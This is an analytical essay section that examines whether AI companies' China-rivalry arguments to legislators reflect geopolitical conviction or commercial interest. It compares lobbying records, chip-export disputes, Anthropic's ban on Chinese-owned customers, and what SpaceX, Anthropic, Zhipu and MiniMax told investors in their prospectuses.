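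Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups exaggerated a foreign threat because they had privileged information and stood to gain from tougher policies. AI companies do know things about Chinese models that Congress doesn't. But that would also be true if the threat were real, so the comparison is a reason to check the companies' claims rather than to reject them.

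### Facebook and Chinese competitors

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A photographer captured his notes, which included an answer in case a senator suggested breaking up Facebook. According to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), the notes called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and said a breakup would strengthen Chinese ones. Zuckerberg also warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Transformer points out that he had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, when he went jogging in Tiananmen Square.

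Almost any company would oppose its own breakup, so we don't need an earlier document to establish that Facebook would have done so even without China. The notes are also weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's beliefs than their being private suggests, because he prepared them for a public hearing and they show only what he was ready to say there.

China's later crackdown on its own technology companies is a better test of the industry's argument. In 2019 Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that people were worried about the power of Chinese companies and realized that nobody was going to break those up. In April 2021, during the crackdown, China fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. If the industry's argument had depended on China leaving its companies alone, the argument should have become less common after the crackdown.

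That September, however, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that new antitrust bills endangered national security. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials sent Congress a similar letter. Politico later found that all of them had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies. This supports the idea that the security argument was a tool for fighting the bills, although Beijing's crackdown hadn't undercut every point in the paper. The association also objected that the proposed merger limits would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals, which was still true.

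### OpenAI in Brussels

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the EU's planned AI Act. The paper didn't mention China. Its main request was that the law shouldn't automatically treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight.

OpenAI's reasons were specific and sometimes good. One draft exempted companies that banned risky uses of their models, unless they had reason to think someone might misuse the models. OpenAI pointed out that this would discourage companies from looking for misuse, and suggested exempting those that looked for it and tried to prevent it. It also wanted to be able to make safety updates without a new official assessment each time, and asked lawmakers not to count drafting job advertisements or exam questions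 as high-risk.

TIME obtained the paper and records of OpenAI's meetings through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had objected to. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI contributed. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's aim of making AI safe.

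The paper shows that OpenAI wanted lighter rules before it talked much about China in public. But a warning that America might lose to China would have been an odd way to persuade Europeans, so OpenAI may have left that argument out just to suit its audience.

OpenAI's more recent lobbying allows a fairer comparison, because it lobbied Washington and Brussels within weeks of each other. In March 2025 it told the White House that state AI laws could help China. In April it published a plan for Europe in which Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called on the EU to "reset and rethink" how it regulates AI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules*, OpenAI backed this by citing Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who had called the EU's accumulated rules a drag on European competitiveness. In an updated plan, OpenAI (2026) stressed Europe's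 weak productivity growth, aging population and tight budgets.

OpenAI asked both governments for lighter regulation and gave each a reason suited to that government. The release of DeepSeek's R1 can't explain the difference, because both documents came out after it. But even sincere lobbyists adapt their arguments to the listener. The comparison shows that OpenAI has reasons to want lighter rules that don't depend on America beating China. Both a purely commercial company and one with mixed motives would have such reasons.

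### Altman on licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for more regulation, suggesting that the government might require licensing and testing for AI models above a certain level of capability (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He also proposed an agency that could take away a company's license. He didn't name China in his opening statement, but he did say American leadership was critical because AI should be developed with democratic values.

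Two years later, Altman told a Senate hearing on winning the AI race that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies could release powerful models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him asking instead for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The request itself changed, not just the framing. One possible explanation is geopolitical. Altman may have thought in 2023 that the United States was far enough ahead that licensing wouldn't threaten its lead, and changed his mind after DeepSeek. The commercial explanation is at least as good. In 2023 OpenAI led the market, and a licensing system could have burdened companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it was launching models every few months against strong competitors, and could have lost customers while waiting for approval.

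Altman had tried to address the first of these points in 2023 by saying that new laws shouldn't stop smaller companies, open-source developers or researchers working at a smaller scale. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attack on startups, but Google and Anthropic would still have needed licenses.

Altman's proposal was also largely compatible with OpenAI's European lobbying. The EU's draft could have placed heavy obligations on GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling, while his threshold might have applied only to future models. A company can consistently support strict rules for later while opposing them for now, and can do so at little expense.

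China became more prominent in Altman's arguments before DeepSeek's breakthrough and Trump's return to office. He had used China in his 2017 pitch to intelligence officials, and in July 2024 he wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. So those two later events may explain why OpenAI talked about China more in 2025, but they can't explain why it started doing so.

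### OpenAI's comment on the AI Action Plan

OpenAI framed AI as a security issue most fully in its 15-page comment, dated March 13, 2025, on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the comment. OpenAI (2025) grouped its requests under five headings and connected each to the rivalry with China.

| Ask | Argument involving China | What OpenAI would gain anyway |
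|---|---|---|
| Protect the right to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data regardless | Protection against lawsuits by authors and publishers |
| Override state laws on frontier models | States can't easily enforce their laws against Chinese companies | Fewer rules and less liability |
| Support data centers with loans, tax credits and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects | Cheaper computing, sooner |
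| Approve AI tools for federal use more quickly | China has ambitious plans for AI in its own government | More government customers |
| Ease exports to friendly countries and keep China locked out | The world should build on American systems | Larger foreign markets |

Copyright is the clearest case of an old request backed by a new argument. In 2019 OpenAI told the US patent office that training AI on copyrighted material was fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In evidence to Britain's House of Lords that became public in January 2024, it said nobody could train a leading model without such material, and a model trained only on very old books wouldn't meet people's needs. In March 2025 it told the White House that if Chinese developers could use the data and American ones couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over".

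That argument has some force, since a Chinese developer probably would ignore an American court. But Congress could solve this problem without giving OpenAI everything it wanted. It could let every American developer train on any published work, as long as they paid the authors a fixed fee. American developers would then have the same data as Chinese ones, though OpenAI would have to pay a lot for it. A company that cared only about keeping up with China should be fairly happy with that, but OpenAI asked for fair use, which would cost it nothing.

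The same check works for state laws. In 2025 OpenAI complained about 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, warning that they could slow innovation. It proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models. A single mandatory federal standard would also remove conflicts between state laws, and Altman's 2023 licensing proposal could have provided one. The risk of falling behind China might justify a light federal standard, but it is harder to see why it would require a voluntary one.

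OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to give data centers priority for turbines and transformers ahead of other buyers. It suggested exempting some AI projects from environmental review on national security grounds. These measures would probably speed up American AI as a whole, so someone worried about China could reasonably support them. They would also help a company trying to build data centers faster than its American competitors.

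OpenAI urged the government to pursue custom models for classified work, such as nuclear tasks. This proposal looks less commercial, since such work might have no commercial market. But OpenAI wanted the government to pay for it, and the contracts could have led to others, so the proposal didn't clearly involve a sacrifice.

OpenAI said that its proposals came from its earlier Economic Blueprint, except for the copyright proposals, which updated the Blueprint. It had published the Blueprint a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 is unlikely to have prompted most of the proposals. But OpenAI also discussed Chinese competition in the Blueprint, so the document can't show what the company wanted before it began making security arguments.

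### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

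Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and had plenty of commercial reasons to oppose the bill. But its argument about China predates the campaign. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written in an essay against AI safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. Because the firm used security framing from early in the debate, comparing its lobbying before and after it adopted that framing doesn't help much in telling its motives apart.

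OpenAI opposed SB 1047 as well. In an August 2024 letter, it argued that the bill could drive engineers out of California and that Congress, rather than a state, should handle questions so important to national security. Anthropic, whose leaders talk about China at least as much, concluded that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Since both companies believed that America had to stay ahead of China, at least one company's position must have depended on something else, whether its business interests or its view of how dangerous the models were.

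The campaign continued after the veto. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said in television and Facebook ads in 2025 that America was in an AI race with China and had to protect its edge. Its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters also defended as necessary to beat China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

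### Political funds in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections). Transformer reports that it raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta started two super PACs of its own, one focused on California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards and tighter controls on chip exports.

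These sums are large, but they aren't costly signals of a geopolitical motive, because lighter regulation could easily be worth more than $100 million to the companies and investors who gave the money. Anthropic's donation is a little harder to explain commercially, because the safeguards would apply to Anthropic too. But Anthropic already did much of what such laws required, so the laws might have cost its competitors more.

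One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Its early ads attacked his past work at the data company Palantir because of Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities. The ads were aimed at Democratic primary voters, who were more likely to care about immigration than about an AI race. The organizers evidently chose whatever message they thought would work, so the fund's statements about China are weak evidence of what its donors want.

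A better test would be whether donors support a candidate who favors both strict limits on chip sales to China and strict safety rules for American developers. A donor concerned mainly about China would have a reason to support that candidate, but one concerned mainly about regulation would not.

### Studies of hearings and submissions

Two academics have studied how companies talk about China when they address the government. One of them, Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted statements by theme, mostly in passages of about three lines, and found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies advance the nation's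 values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

The hearings took place before Trump's return and DeepSeek's breakthrough, so the study is good evidence that neither event created the framing. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators to weigh security concerns against preserving America's lead. But AI nationalism is a broader category than security framing. Leach includes Altman's plea to protect small companies because it appeals to the American dream. The category also covers testimony from the head of Deep Media, who warned senators against copying Chinese regulation. He presented strict rules as un-American rather than saying they would help China win.

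Leach doesn't report how often each theme appeared, and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one passage and 16 in another. The claim that senators got these ideas from industry is also hard to establish from the hearings alone. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, said at the first hearing that he worried Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, but politicians had been worrying about Chinese AI since 2017.

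Gilad Abiri, a law professor, focused on written submissions, including those that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon sent to the White House in March 2025. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He shows that companies used national security to argue for specific policies. Google, for instance, asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, saying this would protect national security and help American innovation.

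NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, published 10,068 of them. Abiri read only a handful closely and didn't code a sample, so the study can't show how common the argument was. That matters less here, because these few companies are the ones whose motives are in question. A bigger problem is that Abiri treats the companies as telling one shared story, although they asked for different things. Amodei warned Congress in 2023 of grave threats to national security within two to three years, and Abiri reads this as encouragement to go faster. But Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly, which could slow its own releases.

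Neither study compares what the same company asked for over time, but the material for such a comparison exists. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests related to AI, and used language models to find the evidence that each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study didn't look at arguments about China. Researchers could use the same collection to find companies that commented both before and after 2025, list what each one asked for, and have readers who didn't know the dates judge which items were the same.

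### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to beat China, but they have spent years asking for opposite rules on chip exports. Nvidia argues that if it can't sell to Chinese developers, Huawei will, and the world will end up building AI on Chinese hardware. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took a similar view. Anthropic argues that chips are what Chinese developers lack most, and that selling them would give away America's main advantage.

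Nvidia has much more revenue at stake. It earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its sales. That April the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese market could soon be worth $50 billion a year.

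Nvidia has asked for much the same policy throughout, but its reasons have changed. In May 2023 Huang told the Financial Times that export controls could do enormous damage to American technology companies. By 2025 he was also saying that they could make America lose the AI race. This fits the pattern of an instrumental argument, though the two reasons are related, because a chipmaker that loses a large market has less to spend on research.

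In the summer of 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. If Beijing was determined to use domestic chips, Nvidia's argument that sales would keep China dependent on American ones seemed weaker. Nvidia kept pressing for access. It could reply that the earlier controls had pushed China toward its own chips, and that this proved its point. Because Nvidia could defend its argument whether or not China bought the chips, the argument is hard to use as a test of the company's sincerity.

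Anthropic's position costs it much less. It makes no chips and doesn't sell in China, so export controls don't directly reduce its sales. The controls slow its Chinese competitors and may also leave more chips for American buyers, which is one reason Microsoft and Amazon supported a 2025 proposal to give American customers priority. No public figure shows how much the controls are worth to Anthropic.

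Anthropic and Nvidia have accused each other of arguing in bad faith. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia said it should compete rather than tell "tall tales". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he wanted every developer to meet higher standards.

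Still, Anthropic's position carries commercial risk. Nvidia supplies some of Anthropic's chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company that cared only about money would probably have been more tactful in public about the main business of an investor and supplier. But Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so Nvidia had limited power to punish it.

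### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

On September 5, 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are majority-owned by businesses from China or other countries where it doesn't offer its models. Until then, Chinese companies could use its models through foreign subsidiaries. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then more than $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%.

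No law required the ban, and the executive accepted that some customers would go to Anthropic's rivals. The ban is therefore much better evidence of a geopolitical motive than a speech or a request for export controls. It is also the only action in these cases for which a company gave a rough estimate of the money it gave up.

The ban probably cost Anthropic less than the lost revenue. The company was short of computing power and had begun imposing weekly limits on its heaviest users a week earlier, so it could give some of the freed capacity to other customers. Suppose it lost $200 million in sales, which is within the executive's range. If half of that would have been profit, and Anthropic recovered 40% of the profit by serving others, the ban would have cost it $60 million. (Both percentages are invented.) The ban would be a costly signal only if its commercial benefits were worth less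 than that.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies could bring it substantial commercial benefits. Anthropic said that these companies might have to share data with Beijing's intelligence services, and also that they could use its models to improve their own and compete with American companies. ByteDance, for example, offered Claude inside Trae, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's own. The ban therefore protected Anthropic from copying and removed a good model from a competitor's product. A company with purely commercial motives might have done the same, especially if it expected the copying to get worse.

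The ban has also been useful politically. When Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of exploiting fear to win favorable regulation, Amodei cited the lost revenue in the company's defense. He did so again in February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude. A company loses less by giving up revenue if it can use the sacrifice to improve its reputation, and Anthropic could have expected to do so when it announced the ban.

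Even so, if the ban was clearly good for business, OpenAI and Google had much the same reasons to impose one, yet neither had announced a similar ownership rule when Anthropic did. They may have had less to fear from copying or more to lose in sales, but the simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders put some value on keeping their models from Chinese companies beyond the benefit to the business. The evidence for this would be stronger if Anthropic had cut off a large Chinese-owned customer that wasn't developing AI, since that would have cost it revenue without weakening a competitor.

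## What companies tell investors and what they tell legislators

AI companies describe their rivals to both investors and politicians, and the two descriptions can differ a lot. This indicator measures how much they differ when the same company addresses both audiences within about six months. The comparison is appealing because the company, its products and the Chinese threat change little in that time, so the main difference is the audience.

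Much of the difference between what a company tells investors and what it tells legislators would appear whatever its motive, because the law and the occasion shape what it says to each audience. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that the company tells investors the truth and misleads legislators.

### Legal duties to each audience

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which investors read. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the filing misstates an important fact or misleads them by omitting one, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they checked the facts with reasonable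 care.

The company must also list the main risks to the investment. It has little reason to leave one out, because a warning has almost no downside and helps its defense if investors sue later. Risks take up about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A mention of China on such a list shows only that the company could lose money because of China.

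Witnesses before Congress commit a crime if they knowingly make a false statement about something important. But prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which is very difficult when it is a prediction or an opinion. Witnesses can also choose what to emphasize. A chief executive who warns senators that America could lose the AI race doesn't have to add that the company's closest competitor is also American.

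A prospectus is therefore the better source for facts about the business, such as who its competitors are. But a company must disclose what affects the investment, not why its executives want to succeed. An executive who cared only about beating China would still have to warn investors about competition from Google. Hearings have the opposite bias, toward geopolitics, because legislators who call a hearing on China expect witnesses to discuss more than market share.

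### Coding what a company says about China

An observer can compare the two kinds of document by marking each passage about China with one or more of four codes.

| Code | What the company is saying | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Chinese developers compete for its customers, staff or capital | "Low-cost Chinese models may reduce our prices" |
| Risk | China, or a government's response to China, could harm it | "Foreign spies may steal our model weights" |
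| Market | It sells in China, would like to, or has chosen not to | "We don't offer our products in China" |
| Reason for policy | Government should do something because of China | "Congress should fund data centers to keep our lead" |

The observer should record whether each code appears in a document, not how often, since a prospectus may be fifty times as long as a witness's opening statement. A company with several businesses needs a separate set of codes for AI. Two people should code the passages independently, with the company's name blacked out, then compare their results.

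Almost any company would discuss competitors and risks in its prospectus and save its policy arguments for Congress. If 85% of mainly commercial companies and 80% of mainly geopolitical ones did this, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so the pattern would be almost useless as evidence of either motive.

Departures from the pattern are more useful. Suppose a company tells investors in its prospectus that it will give up profitable sales to keep its technology from China. If, to use invented figures, 3% of mainly commercial companies and 15% of mainly geopolitical ones would write that, the passage favors a geopolitical motive by 5 to 1. Contradictory factual claims would also be informative. A company can reasonably stress different things to different audiences, but it can't honestly tell Congress that China is about to overtake it while telling investors that no Chinese company is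 close.

### SpaceX's competitors

SpaceX became an AI company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Its prospectus shows how a frontier developer describes its rivals to investors. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1, has a passage on AI competition that names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with "various open source model providers", but no Chinese model developer. The same passage lists TikTok, created by the Chinese company ByteDance, as a competitor to SpaceX's social network X, so SpaceX wasn't avoiding Chinese names altogether.

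The phrase about open-source providers makes the passage hard to classify, because Chinese developers make most of the best downloadable models and SpaceX may well have had them in mind. An observer should mark China as a possible competitor.

A search for the word "China" in this filing would be misleading. In its general warning about competition, SpaceX writes that satellite launch companies based in China "may benefit from government support, favorable regulatory environments, or strategic national prioritization", which could be mistaken for a statement about the AI race.

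Elsewhere in its prospectus, SpaceX points out that American electricity generation grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast. The comparison helps to sell shares by leading into SpaceX's plan to put solar-powered data centers in orbit, which it hopes to start doing as early as 2028. In a letter to Congress, the same comparison would probably introduce a request for faster permits.

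Anthropic, one of the rivals SpaceX names, has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what SpaceX's AI division earned in the first quarter of 2026. If SpaceX mainly wanted to beat Anthropic, it might have kept the chips for Grok. It may have agreed to the deal because it wanted America to win and was glad to see a stronger American developer use them. But its AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025, so it may have signed simply because it needed the money.

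This is weak evidence of why SpaceX is building AI. Its customers mostly choose between Grok and other American products, so its prospectus would name the same rivals even if Elon Musk, its chief executive, were preoccupied with China. The filing is more useful as a baseline for comparison with Anthropic, which talks about China far more.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, five months after publishing a long policy paper on competition with China, so the two documents are close enough in time to compare. The table also draws on what the company told Congress in 2025.

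| Code | To legislators and the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips and copying American models | Companies in less regulated countries may develop products faster, and others may copy Claude and sell more cheaply |
| Risk | Authoritarian governments could use AI for mass surveillance | Hacking, espionage, a conflict over Taiwan, and new government restrictions |
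| Market | American companies shouldn't supply China with advanced chips | New rules could shrink the market Anthropic can serve |
| Reason for policy | Yes, throughout | Hardly at all |

The largest difference is in how Anthropic describes restrictions on China. It has asked the government for tougher ones, yet its prospectus describes several kinds as risks to its business. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists them in a summary of the filing's passages on China. Washington could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China. Controls on chip exports have already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world. The Commerce Department could also restrict Anthropic's own models again, as it did in June.

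A company that asks for rules it expects to lose money from would be sending a costly signal, but Anthropic isn't a clear example. It most wants restrictions on chips sold to its competitors, while restrictions on its own models are the most likely to hurt it. It had also already stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, so a law against serving them would cost it little more. Risk factors rarely include amounts, so the prospectus doesn't show how much Anthropic expects to lose from these rules.

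Anthropic's statements about distillation are easier to compare. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It warned that models trained this way would lack safeguards and could help people develop weapons or commit cybercrime (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it made similar allegations against Alibaba and asked for better export controls. According to Fortune (2026), this could help a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would limit foreign access to American technology through cloud services when that access poses a serious national security risk.

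Anthropic told investors about the danger, but it also warned them that copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors offer similar ones at lower cost, as Zhou reports. The commercial worry is therefore real and probably important. Anthropic raised it with legislators too. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 that Chinese developers "freeload" on American companies' investment and take their trade secrets (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic gave both audiences both reasons, in different proportions, as one would expect from a company with both motives.

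Anthropic used its strongest language about competition when describing AI that builds better AI, which it calls "closing the loop". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is a commercial reason to pursue one of the most consequential steps in AI development, though Anthropic may also have a geopolitical one.

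A few passages go beyond what investors need to know. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic warned of authoritarian governments building high-tech surveillance states and said it was committed to working with free societies to counteract this. This is only slight evidence of a geopolitical motive, because the company had said the same thing many times before and omitting it from the prospectus would have attracted attention.

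Anthropic can also tell investors that it won't always maximize profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It doesn't mention the United States, and a director could use it to justify slowing down as easily as staying ahead of China.

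Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't fit either motive well. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, according to Nolan. A company that wanted only money, or only American military power, would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic evidently has other reasons for some of its decisions, and anyone who considers only these two motives will misread them.

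### Anthropic's paper on 2028

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months, thanks to strict chip controls, protection against distillation and greater openness across the industry. In the other, China has caught up, which the company warns could bring mass surveillance and make AI safety much harder to monitor, according to a summary by Sherwood News.

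The argument depends on computing power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei's total AI computing capacity would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company attributed the narrower gap between American and Chinese models to smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centers abroad, and distillation. By this reasoning, the gap in models would grow to match the gap in chips if Washington closed off these routes.

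Anthropic had made a similar case to the House's China committee a year earlier. In written answers after a June 2025 hearing, Anthropic (2025) said that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six, and that DeepSeek had probably obtained its chips before the controls of October 2023 took effect. The company could therefore support export controls by citing either a wide gap, as a sign that they work, or a narrow one, as a sign that they need strengthening. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's estimates of the lead are weak evidence of why it wants the controls.

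Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) most directly accused Anthropic of acting from commercial motives. The newspaper, which belongs to China's science ministry, argued that Anthropic needs high prices to recover its spending on computing and fears capable, cheap Chinese models. It cited a comparison in which generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

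The price gap is real. The newspaper has an obvious interest in discrediting the paper, but its argument should be judged on its merits. The argument establishes that Anthropic would profit if Washington followed the company's advice, but not that Anthropic disbelieves that advice.

The dates count against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic began warning about China because it feared cheap competitors. Dario Amodei argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies should secure a lead in AI and slow their adversaries' access to chips. DeepSeek's R1 did not alarm investors until three months later, and Chinese models were not yet taking much business from Claude. Anthropic could have been anticipating the competition, but fear of it better explains how often the company now talks about China than why it started.

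Another test of motive is how companies with similar products behave. In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI also sell closed models that compete with free Chinese ones, yet both signed, which suggests that protecting closed models from cheap competition doesn't fully explain Anthropic's refusal. However, Anthropic had less to lose from restrictions because, unlike Google and OpenAI, it doesn't publish open-weight models. Refusing still had drawbacks, since Axios reported that the company's stances had strained its relations with software developers, policymakers and partners.

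In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, criticizes the paper's reasoning instead of its motives. Anthropic assumes the next few years will settle the contest. If AI takes a decade or more to have its main effects, export controls look worse, because they give China time and a reason to build its own advanced chips and to rearrange supply chains so that future controls no longer work. The newsletter also objects to Anthropic's repeated message that very little time is left to act.

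That criticism suggests checking Anthropic's warnings to Congress that powerful AI is imminent against its business plans. Its plan for investors relies on AI soon taking over much of AI research, and by Mowshowitz's count the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The warnings would look tactical if Anthropic were planning as though powerful AI were decades away, but its plans match them, so it probably does believe in the short timeline. That belief also makes shares in an AI company more attractive and gives Anthropic a reason to hurry whether its rivals are Chinese or American.

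Anthropic published the paper during its legal battle with the Trump administration, so it may also have wanted to remind Washington that they agreed on something.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

The Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, respectively. An observer can apply the same four codes to their prospectuses, replacing China with the United States.

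Zhipu described the United States mainly as a risk. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before sending it American technology. The US government said Zhipu had helped modernize China's military. Zhipu disputed this and told investors that the listing hadn't seriously harmed its business. It compared its performance with that of other Chinese companies, saying it ranked first among China's independent model developers by revenue in 2024.

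MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, much of it from consumer apps, and the United States was also part of its market. The company had to warn investors about a lawsuit in California, where Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery accused it of copying their characters in its video generator, and this was a more immediate threat to MiniMax than national rivalry with OpenAI.

These documents are weak evidence that the companies have no political aims, even though they read like those of ordinary companies trying to win customers. Chinese rules on overseas listings forbid filings that disparage the country's laws and policies, and a promise to help China beat the United States wouldn't reassure foreign investors. State-backed funds also own shares in Zhipu and may have aims that the prospectus doesn't mention. The companies don't give public testimony like the testimony American companies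 give Congress, so an observer can't compare what the companies tell investors with what they tell their own government.

### What companies say in private

People try to persuade one another in private too, so it still matters what the speaker wanted from the listener, even in private records that seem free of the conventions of prospectuses and hearings.

Some of OpenAI's earliest emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project for AI. In later emails, the founders again worried that Google's AI company, DeepMind, or its leader, Demis Hassabis, would control AGI.

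The emails are good evidence that OpenAI didn't begin as an American response to China, since the rival its founders worried about was Google, another American company. But they are weak evidence that it began as a business, because OpenAI was a nonprofit at first and its founders were worried about who would control the technology, not who would get the customers. On a strict reading, their motive counts as commercial because the rival's nationality didn't matter, but they were really competing for control. Altman was also trying to recruit Musk, who already distrusted Google, so his email reflects what he thought would persuade Musk as well as what he believed himself.

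OpenAI's founders did discuss China in private. In July 2017, the day after Beijing published its national AI plan, Musk sent OpenAI's leaders a news story about it and warned that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Greg Brockman agreed, and outlined a path on which OpenAI would become a company and eventually a government project. This short exchange is some of the better evidence for a geopolitical motive, because no politicians took part in it. But Musk already wanted OpenAI to change course, and he offered the threat as another reason to do so. Lawyers on both sides also chose which emails to publish, so we can't tell from them how often the founders talked about China.

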